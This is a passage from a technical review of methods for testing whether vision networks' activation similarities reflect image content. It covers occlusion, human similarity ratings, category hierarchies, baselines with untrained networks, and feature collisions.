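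The network probably responded to the scattered black squares as it would to a crossword. Jain and colleagues measured predictions, but the last-layer activations must also have changed for the predictions to change. A fall in a similarity score for such images therefore can't be attributed to the missing part of the object alone. *Classification of Occluded Objects using Fast Recurrent Processing* (2015) makes the same point about hidden neurons, describing the effect of blanking out the middle of CIFAR-10 images as distortion more than missing data.

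Covering the background with an identical patch helps measure this effect but can't remove it completely, because a patch has different edges against water than against scales. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes another check, which subtracts the activation vector of the occluded image from that of the original and tests whether the difference is consistent across photographs. If covering the left eye changes the activations of different dogs in the same way, the network may represent those eyes as corresponding parts. The patch itself could also cause a consistent change, so the test should include patches in random places.

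### Alternatives to a black patch

Changing the colour of the patch does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues used eight colours in a method that covers parts of an image to identify which ones are important. For ResNet-50, the parts it identified with different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen parts would.

With vision transformers, a researcher can remove parts of an image without feeding black pixels into the network, by deleting the tokens (vectors) that represent the covered patches before the first layer. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small vision transformer usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly with the tokens deleted. This comparison changes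 both the network and the method of removal, so it doesn't show that transformers handle black patches as well as deleted tokens.

Deleting tokens also shortens the activation vector. A position-by-position score must then use only the patches that remain in both images, while a score based on the average patch vector works as before. Each remaining token carries its position, so the shape of the gap can still reveal the object. Rectangular gaps are therefore safer than gaps that follow the object's outline.

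One option for convolutional networks is to retrain them on images with missing patches. Jain and colleagues found that this made ResNet-50's predictions much more stable. But retraining produces a different network, so a stable score afterwards is weak evidence about the original network.

Inpainting fills the covered area with plausible image content. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends inpainting or blurring, but warns that the choice of inpainter or blur can introduce its own problems. For example, an inpainter may restore the covered tail of a goldfish, which would undo the occlusion.

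Natural occluders are more realistic than coloured boxes, but they add their own features. Kortylewski and colleagues trained networks on uncovered vehicles and tested them on vehicles covered with white boxes and with objects cut out of other photographs. Their compositional network, in the last row, uses features from ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet.

| Network | White boxes, 40–60% covered | Cut-out objects, 40–60% covered | White boxes, 60–80% covered | Cut-out objects, 60–80% covered |
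|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.0% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 62.2% |
| ResNet50 | 91.6% | 73.4% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| ResNeXt | 94.5% | 76.7% | 68.0% | 55.9% |
| Compositional ResNeXt | 98.2% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Accuracy was lower with cut-out objects than with white boxes in every comparison. This does not contradict Jain and colleagues, since a network limited to vehicle labels cannot output "crossword puzzle". *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) reports that networks perform worse with diffuse occluders, which are spread out over the object, than with solid ones. A similarity test should therefore use several types of occluder.

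Photographs with real occlusion avoid pasted edges, but they lack an uncovered original for comparison. They can still be scored against other photographs of the same class and of different classes. With 60 to 80 per cent of the vehicle hidden, ResNeXt correctly classified 75.3 per cent of real photographs and 55.9 per cent of those with pasted objects. The real set contained only 73 photographs at this level of occlusion, and they may have been easier in other ways.

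Tang and colleagues found that people recognised partly hidden objects better when they could see the black surface covering them than when the hidden parts were just deleted. The toolbox by Biscione and colleagues includes a related test with whole shapes, partly covered shapes, and shapes with a notch cut out where the occluder would be. The notched and covered shapes have similar visible features, but people see only the covered shape as continuing behind something. A similarity score that follows human perception should therefore be higher between the whole and covered shapes than between the whole and notched shapes.

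### Stable activations and correct answers

Robustness to occlusion can mean that the activations change little or that the classifier still gives the right answer. The two often occur together, as they did for Shrivastava and colleagues, whose network made its predictions from the same average vector they used for the similarity score. But neither guarantees the other. In Tang and colleagues' study, the activations for partial objects were far from those for the whole objects, yet a classifier trained on AlexNet's activations for whole objects still classified the partial ones well above chance.

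Accuracy can also improve while the activations stay the same. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects the bias from masked pixels by multiplying the network's final class scores by a matrix and adding a constant to each. It fits the matrix and constants so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the original. The hidden layers do not change, so similarity scores computed from them do not change either.

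Kortylewski and colleagues' compositional networks work in a similar way, with a larger change to the classifier. They keep the convolutional layers fixed and replace the usual classifier with a model of which parts appear where in each class. The model can treat any position as occluded and base its decision on the others. The improvement from 55.9 to 83.3 per cent in the table suggests that the fixed features contained information about heavily occluded vehicles that the standard classifier had missed. (The comparison is not exact, because the standard network's own layers were adjusted to the vehicle images.)

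These models also estimate where the occluder is. Models that take their features from VGG-16 located occluders more accurately than those that use ResNet50 or ResNeXt, but the model with the best average accuracy used ResNeXt. Kortylewski and colleagues conjecture that ResNet-type features change less under occlusion than VGG-16's, which helps classification but makes covered and uncovered areas harder to tell apart.

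They did not compare activation vectors directly, but doing so would test the conjecture. When a natural object covers part of a vehicle, similarity to the original image should fall less in ResNeXt than in VGG-16, especially in the last layers. If it does, ResNeXt's higher score would also mean that its activations contain less information about the covering object.

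## Human judgements and category hierarchies as the standard

Class labels only divide pairs of images into same and different. Suppose two photographs of dogs always score about 0.8, a dog and a car about 0.3, and a dog and a wolf about 0.2. The AUC for same-class against different-class pairs is 1, even though the scores rate the dog as more similar to the car than to the wolf. A graded reference measure, such as human ratings or a category hierarchy, reveals this mistake because it also ranks different-class pairs by similarity. Using such a measure is also less circular than reusing the training labels.

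### Collecting human judgements

In the simplest design, people rate the similarity of two images on a numerical scale. This takes a lot of work, because 120 images make 7,140 pairs. People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

In the odd-one-out design, people see three images and choose the one that least resembles the others, without using a rating scale. Picking the car from a dog, a wolf and a car implies that the dog and the wolf are the most similar pair. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements from the THINGS database, which holds 4.7 million from 12,340 people. These cover less than half a per cent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of the database's 1,854 object images.

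The researchers computed the dot product of the network's activation vectors for each of the three pairs of images in a triplet. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the network's odd one out. The network's accuracy is the share of triplets on which this image matches the human choice, and random guessing would be right on one in three.

The dot product can pick a different odd one out from cosine similarity, because it also grows with the length of the vectors. For example, three images might have the activation vectors A = (1, 0), B = (1, 0.2) and C = (3, 3). A and B point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so C is the odd one out by cosine similarity. By dot product, the odd one out is A, because B and C have the largest dot product of any pair, 3.6.

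### Correlating two matrices

Human ratings for every pair of images form a similarity matrix, which a researcher can correlate with the matrix of network scores. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which respond to canine shapes, wheels and streets. Three separate photographs show a dog, a car and a lorry, each on a street, and a fourth shows a wolf in snow. The activation vectors are (1, 0, 2) for the dog, (1, 0, 0) for the wolf, (0, 1, 2) for the car and (0, 2, 2) for the lorry.

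| Pair | Human rating (0–10) | Cosine similarity | Cosine without the street neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 8 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Dog and lorry | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Wolf and car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf and lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and lorry | 9 | 0.95 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarities is 0.56. Its square, R², is 0.32, so the scores account for 32 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Most of the unexplained variation is due to the street neuron, which makes the dog more similar to the car than to the wolf. When that neuron is removed, R² rises to 0.97.

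However, that last column distinguishes only animals from vehicles. When a set of images mixes very different categories, a high R² may mostly reflect the coarse division between them, which is one of several confounds in matrix correlations. Testing images from a single category removes this confound.

### Reweighting and pruning neurons

In 2018, Peterson and colleagues collected human similarity ratings for six sets of photographs. Five sets of 120 photographs each covered a single category, such as animals or fruits, and the sixth mixed categories. They compared the ratings with similarity scores computed from activations in the second-to-last layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The R² values were between 0.2 and 0.6, equivalent to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.77, so the scores followed human judgement to a considerable extent but left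 much of the variation unexplained.

Other comparisons have given weaker results. In *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues cite an R² of 0.07 for complex scenes. They also cite rank correlations from 0.02 to 0.36 for 12 networks in a study with 50,000 images.

Peterson and colleagues then improved the fit by giving each of the layer's 4,096 neurons its own weight:

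s(x, y) = w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆y₄₀₉₆

They used regression to choose the weights that brought s as close as possible to the human ratings. In the four-image example, a small weight for the street neuron would bring the dog closer to the wolf.

A regression with so many weights can fit the ratings it was trained on without predicting any others. Tarigopula and colleagues therefore fitted the weights on 96 images from each set and tested them on the remaining 24, repeating this five times so that each image was tested once. The 96 images make 4,560 pairs, barely more than the number of weights, and only a penalty on large weights keeps the regression from overfitting.

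They also tried pruning, which keeps some neurons unchanged and drops the rest:

1. Remove one neuron, recompute R² on the training images, and put the neuron back. Repeat this for every neuron.
2. Rank the neurons by how much R² fell without them.
3. Start with an empty set and add the neurons in that order, recomputing R² each time.
4. Keep the set with the highest R².

The table gives the average R² on test images.

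| Image set | All neurons, unweighted | Reweighted | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Reweighting helped in three sets and hurt in the other three, while pruning helped in all six. The results varied between test groups, with standard deviations of up to 0.15, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

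If weighting the score using human ratings improves its fit on new images, the layer must contain information about human similarity judgements that the unweighted score does not capture. A low R² for the unweighted score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks this information. But because the improved R² comes from a score built partly from human ratings, it is not evidence that the network's own activations are organised like people's judgements.

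Peterson's and Tarigopula's teams explain the improvement differently. Peterson's team thinks the network has learned the right features but gives them the wrong importance. Tarigopula's team thinks the importance is about right, but irrelevant neurons dilute the relevant ones. The pruning results support the second explanation, since pruning kept only 557 to 830 neurons on average and changed none of their weights. But a regression with thousands of weights is easier to overfit, which could explain why it did worse than pruning.

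Reweighting also reduced VGG-19's classification accuracy from 72.7 to 9.4 per cent. This shows that the importance of features for predicting human ratings of one set of images differs from their importance to the classifier. The reweighted activations may still contain the information about classes, because the final layer was trained on the original activations and a retrained one could compensate for any weight other than 0.

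### DINOv2 and the limit of human agreement

People disagree about similarity, so no score can match all of them perfectly. Researchers estimate the best achievable result, called the noise ceiling, from how well people's similarity matrices agree with one another. A correlation of 0.5 is poor if people's matrices correlate at 0.9, but about as good as possible if they correlate at 0.5.

In *Predicting human perceptual similarity and memory false alarms*, Kurilenko, Le and colleagues (2024) compared several networks with this limit. Two groups of 45 and 54 participants arranged images in an arena, placing similar ones close together. This is faster than rating pairs because moving one image changes its distance from all the others. One set had 25 images from five categories, and the other had 30 images, all from the category "space".

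DINOv2 matched the human arrangements best in both sets. It beat three convolutional classifiers, CLIP and a direct comparison of pixels. In the mixed set, it also beat a matrix that recorded only whether two images shared a category, as did CLIP and a language model that compared written captions. None of the convolutional networks beat the matrix significantly.

DINOv2 was also the only model that did not score significantly below the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. In the space set, the difference was clearly not significant (p = 0.197). In the mixed set, the p-value of 0.00135 was just above the apparent threshold, a strict 0.00125, so DINOv2 probably did fall below the lower estimate there.

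The participants were told to judge visual similarity, and DINOv2 may have done well because its activations represent appearance in detail. A memory test provides a different kind of evidence because participants are not asked about similarity. Another 41 people studied 100 images and later had to pick them out from among new ones. They wrongly recognised 22 per cent of the new images, and presumably made this mistake more often when a new image resembled one they had studied.

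Kurilenko and colleagues measured this resemblance as the smallest cosine distance between a new image and any studied one. CLIP's distance was the only one that, on its own, explained more of the variation in false recognition than the image's category. DINOv2's distance and the category together explained 48.6 per cent of this variation, significantly more than the category alone. Which network seems most human-like therefore depends on which behaviour a researcher uses as the standard.

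### Similarity that changes with context

A photograph of a horse-drawn cart resembles one of a canoe because both show a vehicle, and one of a dog because both show an animal. A person asked to pick the odd one out could reasonably choose the dog or the canoe. Showing a deer next to the three images favours the canoe as the odd one out.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a similarity score that can change in this way. For images i and j and a context image c, it is

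s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are activation vectors after a learned adjustment that includes scaling them to length 1. A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the score is ordinary cosine similarity.

Suppose there are only two neurons, one for animals and one for vehicles, and the vectors are (1, 0) for the dog, (0.7, 0.7) for the cart and (0, 1) for the canoe. The cart then has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with both the dog and the canoe. If the deer doubles the weight of the animal neuron, the score for the dog and cart rises to 1.4 while the score for the cart and canoe stays at 0.7, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

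Born and colleagues tested DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify images, along with versions of all three that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already adjusted to match human judgements. Accuracy on held-out trials improved for all six networks, including the adjusted ones, when the score took the context into account, by up to 15 per cent over a version that did not.

How the researchers made their triplets probably accounts for some of this gain. In the original experiment, people saw a query image among eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen images with one of the six others, which they counted as the odd one out. A person who chose a dog and a cart as most similar to a deer had compared each with the deer, but not necessarily with each other. A score that ignores the query image therefore measures a similarity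 that participants were not asked to judge.

The example still shows a limit of any fixed score, since one number per pair cannot match every judgement if people judge the same pair differently depending on which other items appear with it. When researchers compare a plain score with human ratings, they should at least tell participants which kind of similarity to judge, as Wang and colleagues did by naming the aspect.

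### Identical twins

Human ratings are more informative when some of the pairs are hard to tell apart. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2022) is a good model for such a test, although it is about face identity. The study used 40 pairs of photographs of the same person, 40 of identical twins, who serve as the hard negatives, and 40 of unrelated people of the same gender and race and similar age.

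Parde and colleagues ruled out easier explanations in two ways. They cropped the photographs to the inner face, removing most of the hair, which can be enough to match two faces. They also used each person in only one pair, so the pairs were independent, unlike those in a full similarity matrix.

The network was trained to identify faces on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. Cosine similarities from its second-to-last layer separated same-person pairs from pairs of unrelated people with an AUC of 1.0, and from pairs of twins with an AUC of 0.96. These figures presumably describe pairs of frontal photographs, since accuracy fell when the viewpoint changed. With 40 pairs of each kind, there are 1,600 ways to compare a same-person pair with a pair of twins. An AUC of 0.96 means that the twins scored higher in about 64 of them, a weakness that testing only with unrelated people would not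 have revealed.

Each of 87 students also rated how certain they were that the two photographs in each pair showed the same person. The table gives their average AUC.

| Viewpoints in the pair | Against unrelated people | Against identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| Both frontal | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| Frontal and 45 degrees | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| Frontal and full profile | 0.869 | 0.652 |

The network performed at least as well as the best participants in almost every condition. But two sets of similarity scores can be equally accurate and still rank the pairs differently, so Parde and colleagues also correlated the network's scores with people's, separately for each of the nine combinations of pair type and viewpoint. Across all pairs, the scores would correlate simply because both people and the network give same-person pairs higher scores. A correlation among twins alone requires that the twins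 who look most alike to people also have the most similar activations.

The correlation was significant in six of the nine conditions, ranging from 0.38 to 0.63. In those six, the network's scores therefore accounted for 14 to 40 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. Two of the other three conditions paired a frontal view with a full profile, and people may have been guessing in those.

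The same design would work for objects. Photographs of dogs and wolves in the same pose, both in snow, could serve as hard negatives for the class "dog", and people could rate every pair. A score that separated dogs from cars perfectly might do much worse on these pairs.

### Class similarity and the WordNet hierarchy

A category hierarchy gives graded similarity without new experiments. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a tree from "entity" at depth 1 to specific terms such as "golden retriever" at depth 18. The deepest ancestor that a dog and a wolf share is "canine", at depth 13, while the deepest that a dog and a garbage truck share is "whole", at depth 4.

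Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, used this tree to test eight networks trained on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. They compared classes instead of individual images, using the weights that the final layer applies for each class:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the weights of every two classes.
2. Keep the strongest links that connect all the classes without forming a loop.
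3. Find the depth of the deepest WordNet ancestor that each linked pair shares.
4. Average these depths.

The networks' averages ranged from 7.08 to 7.64. When Filus and colleagues built the links from WordNet's own similarity measures, the average was about 8.5, so the networks came fairly close. DINOv2 reached 7.68 and CLIP 7.82. Neither has a final layer for these classes, so the researchers compared aggregated image features instead. DINOv2's result is more striking because it learned from images without labels or captions.

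Filus and colleagues regard depths of 7 to 9 as specific. For animals, though, depth 7 is "animal" and depth 9 is "vertebrate", so a link at this depth can still connect a dog to a toucan. The scale also differs between branches. "Coral reef" is at depth 8, so even its best link to another class would be shallower than the link between a dog and a lion, at depth 12. An average depth therefore depends partly on which classes are in the dataset, and would be easier to interpret alongside a value for randomly linked classes.

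EfficientNetV2 linked coral reefs with rock beauties, a kind of fish, although their closest shared ancestor in WordNet is "object", at depth 3. Filus and colleagues suggest that the two often appear in the same photographs. The link is a serious mistake by WordNet's hierarchy, but a person might well call the photographs similar.

They also found that the average depth rose quickly early in training and later declined, which they attribute to the network adapting to its training examples. Neural collapse would have a similar effect, since classes that are equally distant from each other form no hierarchy.

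### Shared names among nearest neighbours

The words people use for an image can also serve as a standard. In the ManyNames dataset, several people have named the object in each photograph. If people call the object in one photograph "dog" or "puppy" and the object in another "dog" or "pet", the photographs share one of three names, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) took 50 of these photographs and found the ten nearest neighbours of each at an early, a middle and a late layer of four networks. In DINOv2 and two classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, neighbours shared more names in later layers. In iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel, neighbours shared few names in any layer, though they shared the most in the middle one. So the last layers of a network are not always the best place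 to look for semantic similarity.

A second test shows why names alone are not enough. Mahaut and Baroni also grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture. In the early layers of every network, more than 48 per cent of an image's neighbours shared one of these groups with it, compared with 15.2 per cent by chance. This share fell in the later layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2. Neighbours in DINOv2's later layers therefore tend to be similar in both name and appearance, so a high score there could come from either.

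### Using one model to judge another

Human ratings are expensive, and some researchers use another network's similarity scores as the reference measure instead. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) measures how similar two CIFAR-100 classes are by the cosine similarity of the vectors CLIP produces from their names. These values were unevenly distributed, so for each of the 100 classes the researchers ranked all the others by similarity and divided the ranks by the number of classes.

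Ranking makes classes easier to compare but discards how similar they are. If the class most similar to "wolf" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the class most similar to "rocket" has one of 0.75, both get the same rank. Ranks can also be asymmetric, since "streetcar" could be the nearest class to "rocket" while many other vehicles are nearer to "streetcar" than "rocket" is.

Class names can also be ambiguous. When Filus and colleagues looked up the CIFAR-100 class "plate" in WordNet, the default entry was home plate in baseball, not the dish, and they corrected it by hand. CLIP could confuse the same two meanings, but the mistake would not be visible in the vector it produces.

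A more serious weakness is that two models can share the same errors. If both were trained on photographs of reef fish in front of coral, both may treat fish and coral as similar. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the true similarity, an error common to both and a small error of its own, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1. The two scores then correlate at 0.95, although each correlates at only 0.69 with the true similarity.

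*What Comes Next?* (2026) reports very strong agreement between two measures of image similarity, CLIP and DreamSim. It evaluates AI systems that illustrate stories, by comparing each generated picture with the original on the next page. Across 32 system configurations, average CLIP similarity had a correlation of −0.982 with average DreamSim distance. (The sign is negative because one is a similarity and the other a distance.) But DreamSim is not independent of CLIP, because it joins the vectors of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO and then adjusts them to fit human judgements (*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, 2024). Averaging over many pictures also hides disagreements about individual ones.

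Using several reference models helps only if they were trained differently. A small set of human ratings for the same images is a better check, because it can reveal errors that all the models share.

### Replacing people when scoring single neurons

Researchers also use similarity scores in place of human participants to measure a neuron's interpretability, which here means how easily a person can tell what makes the neuron active. In the usual experiment, a participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then decides which of two new images also activates it strongly. A neuron is considered more interpretable the more often participants choose correctly.

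*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Zimmermann and colleagues, provides more than 130,000 human responses to such tasks, partly so that others can develop automated measures. Neither how rarely a neuron was active nor how concentrated its activity was within an image was meaningfully related to its interpretability, so these simple properties could not replace human judgements.

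In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participant with LPIPS, which compares two images by the weighted differences between their activations in several layers of a classifier. For each of the two new images, their program finds the highest similarity to any of the nine strongly activating images, then chooses the new image with the higher value. They then scored neurons more simply, by the average similarity among the five images that activate each neuron most. The score is high if all five show stripes and low if they show a mixture of cars and cats.

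To check whether the program could replace human participants, they compared its choices with those of Zimmermann's participants for neurons in ResNet50. The agreement was good only in the earlier layers, where the AUC reached 0.71. This would make sense if LPIPS mainly measures visual resemblance, because a neuron in a late layer may respond to photographs of dogs that look very different from each other.

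Klindt and colleagues therefore limited their later analyses to an early layer. However, they had checked the score against human data only for single neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, and they later applied it to combinations of neurons as well, in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

Participants in the human task can score above chance without seeing what strongly activates a neuron, because they can rule out an image that resembles the weakly activating ones. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task after replacing the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which give almost no information about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/32.

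This reverses the ranking of the two networks. In Zimmermann's experiment, people were right 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, but against the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 about 27. It also complicates the check on LPIPS, because Klindt's program doesn't use the weakly activating images. Some of its disagreements with people may arise because people answer by elimination, not because they judge similarity differently.

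Colin and colleagues instead asked people to describe what a feature responds to, and scored each description by its CLIP similarity to parts of the images that activate the feature. CLIP was also one of the six networks under test, and it scored highest of the four that had not been trained on class labels. Six other models that link images and text gave similar results, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.94. The result therefore does not depend on CLIP alone, though models trained on images and captions could still share errors.

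*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also checks computed measures of interpretability in user studies and reports that the measures often outperformed the participants. Because a measure can outperform people only when the standard is something other than their own judgements, this result does not show that the measures reproduce what people find similar.

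Colin and colleagues found across six networks that features were easier to interpret when the network's similarities matched human judgements of broad categories. Matching fine-grained judgements made no such difference. The pattern is tentative with so few networks, but it suggests that researchers should report agreement with human judgements separately for broad and fine distinctions.

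## Controls and counterexamples

A similarity score can agree with class labels, altered copies and even human ratings when the network represents little of what the images show. The agreement could come from the pixels, the network's architecture, or backgrounds that photographs of the same object tend to share. Researchers can check some of these explanations by running the same test with something simpler than a trained network. Checking others requires image pairs that ordinary collections lack, or an experiment that changes the network.

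### Pixels, colours and untrained networks

A baseline is the result of the same test with a simpler score. If the simpler score separates the image pairs as well as the activation-based score does, the test is not evidence that the network has learned anything about meaning.

| Baseline | What it compares | Explanation it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | Brightness and colour at each position | The images match pixel by pixel |
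| Colour histogram | How many pixels have each colour, in any position | The images share a palette |
| Untrained network | Activations in the same architecture with random weights | The architecture separates the pairs without learning |

A pixel baseline at chance does not rule out colour as the explanation, because two images can have the same colours in different places. If a bright spot moves one place along a strip of four pixels, from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), the cosine similarity of the pixels is 0, but the colour histograms, which ignore position, are identical. Two photographs of goldfish in blue water can likewise have low pixel similarity but similar colour histograms.

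Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, provide a measured pixel baseline. They trained a small convolutional network on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. They then reduced the activations of each layer to a two-dimensional map and counted how many of each image's six nearest neighbours belonged to its class. The second convolutional layer did better on this measure than the raw images, and Meyes and colleagues conclude that the network needs at least two such layers to extract features that separate the classes. Similar activations within a class in the first layer would therefore be weak evidence of learning. (Maps in two dimensions distort distances, so the comparison is approximate.)

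Pixels explain less in other cases. DINOv2 matched human arrangements of photographs better than a direct pixel comparison did in the tests by Kurilenko and colleagues. But a baseline often explains part of a result, and partial correlation estimates how much remains. If s is the network's score, h the human rating and p the pixel similarity, then

r(s, h without p) = (r_sh − r_sp · r_hp) / √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_hp²))

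Suppose the scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings and at 0.7 with pixel similarity, which itself correlates at 0.5 with the ratings. The partial correlation between the scores and the ratings, controlling for pixel similarity, is 0.40. The scores are therefore still related to human judgement in a way that pixel similarity does not explain, though less strongly than the raw correlation of 0.6. Partial correlation removes only linear effects, and only those of the baselines that the researcher included.

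Untrained networks matter because random weights preserve much of the structure of their inputs. Consider a very wide fully connected ReLU layer with no constants and with weights drawn from a normal distribution. If θ is the angle between two images' pixel vectors, the cosine similarity of their activation vectors is approximately

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

This value falls steadily as θ grows, so the untrained layer ranks pairs in the same order as pixel cosine similarity and has the same AUC. The layer also raises low scores. Two images with a pixel cosine similarity of 0 score 0.32 after one such layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, so a high score in a deep layer can come from depth alone. The untrained InceptionV1 in Black and colleagues' study, whose activations converged regardless of the input, may be an extreme case. Real architectures add convolution and pooling, which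 tolerate small shifts even with random weights, so an untrained copy of the network is often a stricter control than pixel similarity.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compares pairs of networks by correlating their similarity matrices for the same images. Pairs of untrained networks with random weights had an average correlation of 0.619, about the same as pairs trained to recognise shape (0.624) and well above pairs trained to recognise texture (0.408). The untrained networks had learned nothing, so their agreement must have come from the images and the architecture. A network's correlation of 0.6 with another similarity matrix is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained copy would score. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the untrained pairs ran from 0.542 to 0.702, which is a good reason to test several untrained copies instead of one.

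### Causal maps in random networks

Untrained controls are also useful for methods that examine a network in more detail than a similarity score does. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) maps which groups of neurons affect which others. The method gradually changes each input in a set so that a chosen group of neurons becomes less active, and tests whether another neuron's activation also changes. If it does, the method links the group to that neuron. It builds larger groups out of smaller ones.

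The networks were tiny. Each took the two coordinates of a point in the plane and classified the point by quadrant. In networks that Bleher designed by hand, a map contained at most 23 of these links and groups, while in trained networks it contained up to 365. Randomly initialised networks gave maps of comparable size to the trained ones, so this difference is not by itself evidence that training creates rich structure. For one architecture, five of twelve untrained maps were larger than the trained network's map for the same quadrant, where about six would be expected if training had no effect on size.

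Bleher also compared maps by Jaccard distance, which is large when two maps have few links in common. In one of the handcrafted networks, the average activation vectors of adjacent quadrants were closer by cosine distance than those of opposite quadrants. The Jaccard distance was the same for every pair of quadrants, because their maps had no links in common. So inputs can have relatively similar activations even when the causal links between neurons differ. Whether this often happens with photographs is unknown, since the evidence comes from points in a plane and networks with at most eight hidden neurons.

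### Different images with the same activations

If two visibly different images cause the same activations, no formula for comparing those activations can distinguish the images.

ReLU makes such collisions possible because it replaces every negative sum with 0. In the two-pixel network described earlier, one neuron computes p − q and the other computes p + q − 1. The images (0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3) both give the first neuron a sum of 0.2. They give the second neuron sums of −0.6 and −0.2, and ReLU changes both to 0. The two images therefore have the same activation vector, (0.2, 0), and so does every image on the straight line between them.

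Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, prove a general version. Suppose a layer receives d input values and a target image activates N₊ of its neurons, with N₊ smaller than d. Another input produces identical activations if it gives every active neuron the same sum as the target does and keeps the sums of the silent neurons at or below 0. The first condition removes at most N₊ dimensions of freedom, and the second only limits how far the input can move within the remaining dimensions. These colliding inputs form a flat-sided region with at least d − N₊ dimensions, and there are usually infinitely many of them.

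To find such inputs in practice, Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a target image and a starting image.
2. Adjust the starting image until the neurons that are active for the target have nearly the same sums as they do for the target.
3. At the same time, push the sum of one silent neuron as far below 0 as possible, which moves the image towards a corner of the region.
4. Repeat with other silent neurons to find more corners, then mix the corner images in random proportions.

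They tried this on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons that classified 96.64 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. The target was a 7. When they started from a picture of another digit, the resulting images clearly did not show a 7, but the network classified all 2,000 random mixtures as 7 with a confidence of 1.0.

The method also worked on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. To make the differences easier to see, Li and colleagues ran another search limited to blends of patches from real photographs. They started from a picture of a church and matched its activations to those of a picture of a cleaver. VGG-16 classified every sampled blend as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 0.800, compared with 0.999 for the cleaver picture. The lower confidence means the activations were close but not identical.

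Matching predictions are also only indirect evidence of matching activations, because many different activation vectors can lead to the same class. If two images do have matching activations in one layer, the difference between them is lost in that layer and the later ones, but earlier layers may still separate the church from the cleaver. Comparing scores across layers can therefore show where the difference disappears.

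Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if an observer cannot tell them apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that causes nearly the same activations in a network as another image. A researcher can generate one from random noise to match a goldfish photograph's activations at a chosen layer, then ask people what it shows. If they see a goldfish, the network has discarded only details that people don't need to recognize it. If they see noise, the network has discarded something that people need, which researchers call excessive invariance. Li and colleagues' MNIST images are examples, since the network's response stayed the same after a change that removed the 7.

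Tests on ordinary pairs of photographs cannot rule out that someone could optimise an image to score as similar to an unrelated one, such as a photograph of a goldfish. If a score ranks 10,000 independently drawn pairs without error, the true error rate for pairs drawn the same way is probably below 0.03 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3/n for n pairs). That limit does not apply to optimised images, because the sampling would never produce them, however many photographs were collected.

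Such images count against the broad claim that nearly equal activations mean nearly equal content, but the score could still track meaning within a certain kind of photograph. That may be enough for most uses. Someone sorting holiday photographs will never encounter a blend of church patches that produces the activations of a cleaver, so the score may work well for them. These images matter more where people have a reason to create collisions, for example to get an altered picture past a copy detector.

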